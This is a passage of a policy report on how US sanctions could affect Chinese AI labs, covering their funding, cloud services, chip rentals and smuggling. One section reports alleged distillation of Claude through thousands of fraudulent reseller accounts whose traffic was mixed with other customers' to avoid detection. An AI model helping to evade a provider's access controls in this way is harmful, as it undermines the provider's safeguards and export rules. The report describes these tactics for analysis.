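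wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the change at Moonshot. The company buys back its investors' Cayman shares, and the investors can then put the money directly into the Chinese company. Beijing has been pressing companies to do this before they list, for reasons of transparency and governance, and Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, links Moonshot's overhaul to new Chinese rules. The change also happens to leave Washington with less to freeze. MiniMax still has a Cayman parent.

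### Chinese backers with American business

Designating Moonshot would not block Alibaba merely because it owns part of the company. Alibaba could legally keep its stake, provided that its American staff took no part in managing it. New investment would be riskier, because many sanctions programmes make material support for a blocked company a ground for designation. The State Department blocked the MiraclePlus funds over an alleged seed investment.

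The technology groups have a lot to lose. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, Tencent owns the American game studio Riot Games, and CATL licenses its battery technology to Ford. The US government also has reason to hesitate before sanctioning them, since American funds hold large amounts of Alibaba and Tencent stock. Unless an order threatened them with secondary sanctions, these companies would probably keep their existing stakes in the lab but be more cautious about investing in its next funding round.

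That hesitation could hurt a lab more than losing every American shareholder. According to Eastmoney, technology companies provided about 42 percent of the money in DeepSeek's two rounds, which works out to about 65 billion yuan. The state provided about 19 percent. Moonshot depends on Alibaba for more than capital, because Alibaba reportedly lets it use roughly 20,000 Nvidia chips.

### How much the state could put in

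The obvious substitute is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion at the current exchange rate. Even if the fund put all of it into DeepSeek, it could not quite match what the technology companies have invested there. It has put 1 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's rounds. Mint reports that the fund had planned to invest much more in the first round and at some point meant to lead it. It is not publicly known whether the fund or Liang cut the amount.

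The other national funds are larger but suit a frontier lab poorly. The third semiconductor fund has 344 billion yuan to invest in chip manufacturing. It is also a founding partner of the AI fund, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice. The national venture guidance fund aims to mobilise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but for young companies. At its launch in December 2025, officials said it would concentrate on businesses valued below 500 million yuan and invest no more than 50 million yuan in each. Moonshot's valuation is several hundred times the 500 million yuan threshold.

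Local governments help labs pay for compute. In 2025, Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan (about $90 million) for companies that rent computing power, and some provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. But Shanghai's vouchers for the whole city total less than a third of what MiniMax alone spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

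Bank lending is larger on paper. Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of support over five years for the whole AI industry, from chip factories to robots. But banks prefer to lend against buildings and equipment, and a failed training run leaves them nothing to seize. The biggest state banks also have American business to protect, as their retreat from Russian customers showed. A blocked lab would therefore do better to borrow from a small domestic bank or from China Development Bank, a state policy lender with less business in the United States.

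The state money that has mattered most to DeepSeek came from ordinary state-owned companies. China Mobile, China Telecom, CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life each put between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan into the second round. Such companies can afford much more. China Mobile earns over 130 billion yuan in a normal year, more than twice the AI fund's capital. The two telecom operators also have less to fear from the US government than Tencent, because the New York Stock Exchange already delisted them in 2021 under a US investment ban.

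These sums are large relative to what the smaller labs spend. At its early 2026 rate, MiniMax spends about $600 million a year on research and development, which the AI fund alone could cover for about 15 years. But the sums are small compared with American budgets. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, and American spending has risen steeply since. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* contrasts DeepSeek's first round with the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 and the $65 billion that Anthropic raised soon after. Anthropic later raised another $119.5 billion in its stock-market offering. DeepSeek's two rounds total about $23 billion.

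How much this gap matters depends on the supply of chips. An analyst at the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that DeepSeek had no reason to match American computing budgets, because it could not buy the best American chips. If so, extra money would help little, and losing some investors would do little harm. But Eastmoney says that DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round both because the price of high-end Nvidia chips kept rising and out of fear that the AI boom might end. Scarcity can make money more important to a lab, since the same amount of compute costs more. Sanctions that made chips harder to obtain would raise that cost further, just as some investors were leaving.

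DeepSeek, at least, has already raised its money from investors who cannot easily take it back, so it would not have to replace them until its next funding round.

### Is a state yuan worth as much as a private one?

State investors can move quickly when the government favours a lab. In April 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly discussing selling $300 million of shares at a valuation of $10 billion. By the end of October it had raised more than 150 billion yuan, including money from several of China's largest state companies. But those companies invested after private investors had agreed a price and put in their own money. State companies might take longer to fund a lab that private investors had just left.

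The terms of state investment depend on the lab's bargaining power. Most of DeepSeek's first outside investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, give up their votes and hold their stakes for five years. The national AI fund invested directly and kept its votes, as The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports. That was a small concession, because the fund's 1 billion yuan bought about 0.3 percent of the company. A lab with less bargaining power could expect harder terms. Chinese state funds have often asked companies to move operations to a sponsoring city, or to buy back the shares if they fail to go public by an agreed date.

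But private investors make demands too. Some of DeepSeek's investors have pushed it to find more ways to charge its users, and Liang has told them he puts fundamental research ahead of short-term profit. State investors who want a national champion may be more comfortable with those priorities.

State investors may be less comfortable with losses. Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, which Caixin Global attributes largely to computing costs. An official who approves such an investment can face an inquiry if it fails, and in 2022 investigators detained several managers connected with the first national chip fund. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government funds not to judge their managers by the loss on one project or in one year. The instruction should help, but it suggests that fund managers had been avoiding risk. Stock market investors have not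 been patient with Z.ai or MiniMax either, and state companies could keep funding a lab through a slump that left it unable to raise money on the market.

A lab that relied on state money would also depend on one government's favour. The Straits Times, citing The Information, reports that regulators in Beijing have opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot. A Chinese state company might withdraw from a lab that came into conflict with Chinese regulators, while a private investor in Abu Dhabi would have no particular reason to do so.

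Foreign customers have so far tolerated small state holdings. China Mobile invested in Moonshot in May 2026, and by September Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting its newest model. A designation would end a lab's American business regardless of who owned it, so the customers it could lose over state ownership are in Europe and the rest of Asia. They might object to a larger state holding, particularly if they send the lab confidential data. MiniMax would have the most reason to worry because it earns most of its revenue abroad. DeepSeek offers little evidence of how customers would react, since the state's share of the company works out to only about 5 percent.

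## Which American cloud and software services would stop?

Nearly all American cloud and software services would stop, probably within days or weeks. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Apple are US persons, and each would need a licence to keep serving a designated lab. A Chinese lab could switch its own staff to domestic servers and software, many of which it may already have. It would have more trouble replacing the American companies through which it finds foreign users. American competitors' closed models are an unusual case, because Chinese labs allegedly train on the models' answers even though at least one of those competitors already refuses to sell to China.

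### How quickly American suppliers have left

Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch lender owned mostly by Russia's Alfa-Bank, went bankrupt 16 days after the United States sanctioned it. The United States listed the bank on 6 April 2022, according to the insolvency scholar Wessels. Eight days later Microsoft took the bank's systems offline, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a note by the Dutch law firm VBK. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that Amazon gave notice it would withdraw its cloud storage, and that the vendor connecting the bank to Europe's payment system also ended its service.

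The bank was solvent when it failed. It failed partly because it lost its software and partly because other banks had blocked its accounts or refused its payments, and a bank cannot operate if it cannot move money. An AI lab that lost its email could survive longer than the bank did.

The bankruptcy trustees then had to go to court to get the bank's own records. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that doing so would risk criminal and financial penalties and that the trustees should first get an exemption from the American and European authorities. An Amsterdam court gave Microsoft 48 hours to provide access or face penalties of €10 million a day, up to €100 million. VBK suggests that Microsoft may have waited for such an order so that it could justify itself to the authorities afterwards. Amazon cooperated quickly. A designated lab that kept its only copy of any data on an American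 server could expect similar trouble, and a Chinese court might have less influence over the provider than the Dutch court had.

Microsoft moved more slowly when the European Union restricted sales of business software to Russia. It told corporate customers in early March 2024 that they would lose access on 20 March, but did not begin the shutdowns until mid-May (*Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says*, The Moscow Times, 2024). Softline, a Russian distributor, said Microsoft was disconnecting customers in batches of five to ten (Interfax, 2024). Customers stood to lose their stored data as well as the software, but had two months to copy it. In another case involving EU sanctions, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with Russian ties, and restored them within days (Lawfare).

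The best-known recent case concerns Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), whom President Trump sanctioned in February 2025. That May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. He moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft confirmed that a sanctioned official had lost access, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade*, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. The two statements are compatible because Smith was talking about the court, not Khan.

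Who disconnected Khan remains in dispute. In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision. One MP objected that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanctions and that Khan was cut off as a result. Milward replied, "We did," then added that the court can switch its own users on and off, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026).

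Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which of their employees may use it, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That argument might help a sanctioned employee of an unsanctioned organization, but it would not help a designated lab, which is itself the customer.

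Amsterdam Trade Bank is therefore the closest precedent for a lab, and it suggests a major provider might wait about a week before cutting off service. OFAC could allow more time with a wind-down licence, as it did for MiraclePlus's business partners. But such a licence wouldn't require suppliers to continue, and a cautious one may stop as soon as its lawyers have read the designation.

### Servers and office software

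A lab's cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft or Google would have to end wherever the servers were. Contracting with the provider's foreign subsidiary would not protect the lab, because the American parent runs the platform. Amsterdam Trade Bank lost its systems even though it was a Dutch customer. The judge in that case complained that Microsoft had played hide-and-seek over which of its companies the trustees should sue.

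In mainland China, local companies operate the American clouds. 21Vianet runs Microsoft's, while Sinnet and NWCD run Amazon's. These operators are not US persons, but they depend on Microsoft and Amazon for their software and updates, and would probably stop serving a designated lab to protect that relationship.

The replacements are well established. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance all rent out servers in China, and some of them also have data centres in Singapore and elsewhere from which a lab could serve foreign customers. Outside China, Alibaba and Tencent would have to weigh the risk to their own American business. Copying files to a new provider is fairly quick, but engineers also have to rewrite any software that relies on the old provider's databases and management tools. That would probably take weeks for a lab that had prepared and months for one that had not. (Finding comparable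 American chips to rent is a separate and harder problem.)

Office software would be even easier to replace. Chinese companies commonly use ByteDance's Feishu, Alibaba's DingTalk or Tencent's WeCom for messages and meetings, and Kingsoft's WPS for documents. A lab's foreign offices are more likely to use Google or Microsoft products, and those that do would have to switch. Programs already installed on the lab's own machines, including Nvidia's CUDA tools, would generally keep running, but the lab could lose updates and technical support.

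A lab could also lose its web address. An American company, Verisign, runs the registry for every address ending in .com, including deepseek.com. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 addresses used by a sanctioned Iranian broadcasting group, saying the group had used American domain names without a licence from OFAC. One of its channels, Press TV, was soon back at an address ending in .ir. A Chinese lab could just as easily move to an address ending in .cn, but customers whose software sends requests to the old address would have to change their code, and some might switch suppliers instead.

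### Code hosting

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is where most of the world's software developers store code and discuss changes to it. OFAC put full blocking sanctions on Sberbank and Alfa-Bank on 6 April 2022 (Willkie, *US issues new Russia-related sanctions, general licenses and a new EO*, 2022). By mid-April, Russian users were reporting that GitHub had suspended the banks' accounts. Companies kept access to their code for a couple of hours, while individuals lost theirs at once, according to WN Hub's *GitHub starts blocking accounts of Russian devs and companies, including sanctioned banks*.

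The suspensions also disrupted projects unconnected to the banks. Squires (2022), the maintainer of two testing tools for Apple developers, found that several Russian contributors had vanished from his projects, along with their comments, bug reports and proposed changes. Only the code he had already accepted remained. GitHub restored the missing material by 21 April and explained that it had built its suspension tool for spammers, whose posts it normally wants to erase.

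Squires thought some of these people might merely have worked for a sanctioned bank in the past. A lab's engineers could lose their personal accounts too, at least until they appealed. GitHub's current policy bars blocked parties from using any of its features and bars anyone else from using the site on their behalf. GitHub also believes the law prevents it from letting some restricted users download their own private code.

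If GitHub closed a lab's account overnight, the engineers would still have the code. GitHub is built on Git, and developers who use Git normally copy a project's whole history to their own computers before they change anything. The lab could lose the discussions, bug reports and automatic tests that ran on GitHub's servers, unless it had made separate backups. It could move its code to Gitee, a Chinese host, or run open-source hosting software on its own servers.

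GitHub began working with OFAC in 2019 to restore full service in Iran, and its *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a licence covering individuals and organisations, private and public code, and free and paid accounts. The licence shows that Washington is willing to let ordinary developers in an embargoed country use an American code host, but GitHub still excludes blocked parties. A blocked lab that wanted similar treatment would need its own licence, which could take two years to get, even though the lab could replace GitHub in an afternoon.

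Some providers might stop serving a lab before OFAC designates it. In its *Trade Compliance* rules, GitLab, an American rival of GitHub, groups companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, with those on OFAC's blocked list. A lab could therefore lose GitLab's services just by being placed on the Entity List.

### Foreign users who come through American companies

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main site where developers look for open models. It would have to close a designated lab's account. The lab could still publish its weights on ModelScope, a similar site backed by Alibaba, or on its own website, but developers outside China are less likely to look in either place. Whether Hugging Face could keep copies that other users had uploaded depends on the legal status of published weights.

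App stores are harder to avoid. Apple removed Sberbank's app after the 2022 designation. Sberbank then released apps under other names, and Apple removed those as it found them. People who already had the app could keep using it, but new iPhone users had to use the bank's website. Android users had an easier time because they can install apps without Google's store.

A Chinese lab would lose access to Apple's app store in China as well as abroad. Unlike Google's store, Apple's operates in mainland China, where Android users download apps from stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers. Apple would have to remove a popular Chinese chatbot from its Chinese store or ask OFAC for a licence. Beijing would probably object to the removal. Chinese users could still use the chatbot through a browser or inside WeChat.

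American clouds could also sell the labs' models for them, and a designation would end any deal that came out of Moonshot's talks with them. Where a lab's weights are free to download, an American cloud might try to run its own copy, if the law on published weights allowed it. Customers would notice little difference, but the lab would get no fee and learn nothing about how customers used the model.

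Much of this demand already comes through intermediaries. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models made up at least 30 percent of business use in every week from February to July 2026, according to Nikkei Asia figures cited by Singh. As an American company, OpenRouter would have to stop sending requests to a designated lab's own servers, though it could in principle send requests for an open model to another host. Requests for a closed model would have nowhere else to go, so in this respect a designation would hurt a lab more if it had not released its weights.

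### American models as training material

A lab can also use an American company's models to train its own. In distillation, engineers send a stronger model many prompts, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. They can also have the stronger model mark their model's work, and use the marks to train it. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling another company's model without permission is controversial.

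In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers and grade other answers. MiniMax allegedly concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and switched almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

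Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

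In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, for Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal system to distil American models on a large scale without being noticed. The Chinese embassy issued a denial, and a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of politicising technology, according to AsiaOne. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

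Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish how much the labs gained. Anthropic claims that their advances depend "in significant part" on American models but offers no measurement, and it has an interest in the answer as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. According to an analysis in Just Security, China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, but the analysis relies largely on the same disclosures by American companies, so it adds little independent evidence. The State Department was more dismissive of the results, saying in an April cable that models distilled without permission can look comparable on selected tests but don't match the full performance of the original.

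DeepSeek's own research gives a better idea of what distillation can do. In January 2025 the company described training several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own larger models. One small model scored 72.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The same starting model scored 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers.

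By that standard, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are a lot of material, and DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are a modest supplement. But the experiment used a small student model and a much stronger teacher, and a lab whose model is already close to the frontier has less to learn from another model's answers. Nobody outside the labs knows how many of the exchanges were used in training.

The timing also limits what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Anthropic released Fable only in June 2026, and the US government had it withdrawn about a month before Kimi K3 came out. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and probably took months to train. Fable's answers could have improved K3's coding or tool use in the last stages of training, but most of the training must have come earlier. Moonshot might have used older American models for that earlier training,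 as Anthropic alleges it had done before.

Distillation therefore looks like a shortcut to particular skills rather than the source of a lab's whole model, though it could save months of work. The lab can replace some distillation from American models by using its own best model as the teacher, as DeepSeek did, or by paying experts to write examples and mark answers. Neither would let the lab copy new skills from a better American model.

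### What sanctions would add to rules that labs already evade

Sanctions would forbid Anthropic to supply the labs, something it already tries not to do. It refuses to sell Claude commercially in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, the labs get around this by buying from resellers, which open large numbers of fake accounts directly with Anthropic and on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller opens another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and made the labs' requests harder to spot by mixing them with those of unrelated customers.

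If a Chinese lab fools Anthropic about its identity today, Anthropic loses some of its advantage but hasn't broken sanctions law. If the lab were blocked, Anthropic could be liable even if it didn't know who the customer was, because OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge or intent. In practice, OFAC is lenient with companies that took reasonable care. American developers and the clouds that resell their models would therefore have a reason to check identities more strictly and keep records of those checks, though some of the burden would fall on honest customers.

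Resellers would face more risk too. A broker who breaks Anthropic's terms might lose his accounts or, at worst, lose a lawsuit. One who knowingly bought access for a blocked lab could face American penalties for causing a sanctions violation, or be designated himself. A Singapore software company with other American suppliers would probably stop reselling to the lab, but a Shenzhen broker who lives off fake accounts has much less to lose, and the labs may rely on brokers like him.

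None of this works unless someone detects the traffic. After the accusation against Moonshot, Semafor's technology editor argued that you "can't stop software at the border" and should harden your own defences instead. But the threat of a penalty is one way to make companies do that. Whatever the law, a lab that needs only a small number of answers can hide them among those of ordinary customers. Sanctions would therefore make it harder to repeat the 13 million exchanges alleged against MiniMax than the 150,000 alleged against DeepSeek.

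## Can sanctions reach American chips that a lab rents abroad or buys from smugglers?

Blocking sanctions could end a Chinese lab's chip rentals from American companies and deter many foreign companies from renting to it, but they would do little about smuggled chips. They would add less now than in October 2026, because since 19 November a BIS rule has required a US licence for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power from American chips to Chinese companies. Sanctions would matter most where that rule has gaps or rests on doubtful legal authority.

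Most of the chips at issue come from Nvidia, an American company. Chinese labs can buy them under a US licence, buy them from smugglers or rent them in another country. Analysts add up different types of chip by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

### Buying under licence

The United States lets Chinese companies buy some advanced Nvidia chips, such as the H200, but not the newer Blackwell chips. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that a BIS rule of 13 January permitted sales of advanced chips to China, and that the next day President Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and those bound for China must first go to the United States for testing, so the import tariff works as an export fee.

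Few H200s seem to have reached China, at least at first. US conditions required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations, according to AI Central, a newsletter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Beijing has made exceptions this year for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* mentions US approval of nearly 900,000 AI chip shipments, but those chips may not all have been delivered.

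ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

A designation would immediately bar Nvidia and AMD from selling licensed chips to the lab, because both are US persons. A lab that had received no licensed chips would lose only the chance of getting them later. Nvidia could still sell H200s to an unblocked Chinese cloud company if BIS allowed it, but it would have to make sure that it was not supplying the lab through that company.

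### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had diverted between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It used a database of alleged diversions and reporting on how many vendors sell smuggled chips and how large their deals are. The alleged diversions add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. Both kinds of evidence are weak, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and the estimate based on vendors depends on journalists having found a representative set of them.

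Official records catch very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement and customs data. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises what it found:

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often inside large contracts for other equipment. An earlier C4ADS study had found $6.48 million of such purchases.
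- Between 2022 and 2025, $13.4 million of chips passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and some went on to Hong Kong.
- The largest amounts moved through companies with hidden owners, and C4ADS traces the ownership of one importer that handled $4.6 billion of chips.

The 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the first two items together come to roughly 700 chips, or about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. Either the estimates are much too high or nearly all smuggled chips travel through shell companies and under false descriptions. The second is more likely, given the size of the cases that prosecutors have uncovered. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at the same price.

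Such convictions have been rare. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that smugglers rarely faced penalties, even though the trade was probably large enough to significantly undermine export controls.

Smuggled chips are harder to use for frontier training than their total number suggests, because a training run needs thousands of chips wired together in one place. Chinese companies have built several large clusters from smuggled chips, including Blackwells, but industry insiders told the newspaper that these clusters fall far short of what training requires.

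### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

A lab that rents chips sends its code and data over a network to a data centre in, say, Johor, Malaysia, and receives the results the same way. The chips never enter China. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) notes that such rentals were not illegal before November. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

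The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports the estimate that rented chips provide 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could provide 32 percent by 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, gives the underlying totals as about 1 million rented H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million in 2026 and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. The institute made that forecast before the new rule, and the 2027 figure now looks unlikely.

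ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips will make up about a fifth of the total in November 2026. But it argues that they matter more than this share suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. The rented share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if only computing power that could train the most advanced models is counted. Anthropic was using about that much at the end of 2025.

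These numbers are all uncertain. In April the same newsletter had put the rented share at more than a third, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claimed to be accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. Data centre operators seldom name their tenants, so analysts guess from the size and ownership of a site. The estimates agree, however, that the rented chips are in very few places. About 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with probable Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor. DayOne runs two, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third.

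That concentration makes renting easier to police than smuggling. A building in Johor with a hundred thousand chips has an owner, a power provider, lenders and a chip supplier that wants to sell it more, and the US government can put pressure on all of them.

### What the November rule requires

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, so a lab can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. (The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes.)

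The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, the measure BIS uses to compare chips. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) implies the same value, since it equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. About 760 H100s therefore reach the limit. The newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, based on Nvidia's published speeds, so about 330 of them are enough.

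This limit is low. A frontier training run uses thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and a busy chatbot can need more than 760 to answer its users. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects the limit to cover almost any AI data centre with Chinese customers.

An operator also can't stay under the limit just by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share work and copy data as a unified whole. Two unconnected sites would count separately, but they would be much less useful for training a single model.

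The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese lab, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country that needs a licence. Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge each application separately and has published no criteria.

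Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month.

The first effects came quickly. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that the rule and the American campaign against distillation together were a "total lockdown" in the short term. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed model releases for lack of advanced chips. It also cites Bloomberg as reporting that data centres in the region now have idle computing power.

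### Where the rule may leak

The clearest gap is inside the United States, where a Chinese company can for now rent chips in, say, Virginia without a licence because the rule covers chips sent to other countries. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies already do this to some extent, but prefer to rent elsewhere because American authorities can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point.

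Another gap is an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that decides which video or product to show someone next. An operator needs no licence if a Chinese customer uses its chips only for that purpose, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The exception excludes systems that generate new content, so no lab could lawfully train a chatbot under it. But a large share of the chips in Johor may belong to a company that builds both kinds of system. DayOne earns 69 percent of its revenue from one customer that has a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk takes that customer to be ByteDance. BIS would have to find a way to check what those chips were used for.

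Intermediaries are harder to rule out. Industry insiders say Chinese companies are already exploring data centres in America and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China. They call such arrangements risky and doubt that the companies could find clusters large enough for training. To discourage wilful ignorance, BIS requires exporters to presume a violation if a foreign data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers.

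The rule's effect also depends on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which had resisted the rule. The department issued it after a scandal that linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips. Huang resigned, but Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and ChinaTalk concluded that enforcement was "up in the air". In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by a little more than a month by the end of 2028.

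### Moonshot's search for servers

Moonshot's case shows how hard it is to establish what a lab rents. The company was first alleged to have had access to GB300 servers in Thailand, which contain an advanced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Server-rental documents in the case are disputed, so they can't be used to establish which machines Moonshot used or on what terms. Moonshot has also reportedly held talks with data centres in Europe, and in November it reportedly cancelled its $150 million contract in Indonesia.

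There is some independent evidence that Moonshot has used Blackwell chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined recent Chinese models and concluded in a post on X that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed theirs on Blackwell hardware, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If he is right, the chips were rented or smuggled, since nobody can lawfully export them to China, but a finished model would not show which of the two happened.

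Even if the Thai allegation is true, Moonshot may not have broken the law, because renting was generally legal at the time. But BIS now says an older rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. BIS has invited companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about such past arrangements contestable.

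The Indonesian contract would almost certainly have exceeded the new limit. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $150 million pays for about 8,600 of them for a year or 2,900 for three years, both well above 760. The landlord would have needed a licence to serve Moonshot, and it could not have known whether BIS would grant one. The new limit would also apply in Europe, because operators in every foreign country need the licence to serve Chinese companies. European operators avoid only the separate requirement for all shipments to the five named countries.

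A designation would make Moonshot's search even harder. Today a European operator can apply to BIS and wait for a decision. If OFAC blocked Moonshot, the operator would also need a bank willing to accept Moonshot's money, and most large European banks would refuse it.

### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and US officials have confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity from Bridge in Malaysia. Critics attacked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because his department kept Megaspeed off the Entity List, but the department has since reportedly listed both Megaspeed and Apex, a unit of Alibaba. Alibaba has issued a denial.

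Observers disagree about whether the listings change anything. Those who think they do can point to the Entity List's licence requirement, which covers ordinary servers, spare parts and software as well as advanced chips. Naming Megaspeed on the list also warns every supplier, so a seller can less easily claim it thought Megaspeed was an ordinary cloud company.

However, the November rule already requires licences for most of what Megaspeed would want to buy, and a listing comes too late to stop it getting the chips it already has. It can keep renting those to customers, subject to the same rule. Its owners could start a new company under another name, as smugglers have often done. Alibaba itself isn't on the Entity List, so it could try to move Apex's work to another subsidiary, though suppliers would look at that subsidiary more closely.

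Blocking Megaspeed would be more damaging than listing it, because a cloud company with billions of dollars of equipment depends on loans and steady payments from customers. The Treasury could therefore do considerable damage to a lab's computing supply without designating the lab. It would need a legal basis for acting against the intermediary, and a criminal investigation alone does not provide one.

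### What blocking a lab would add

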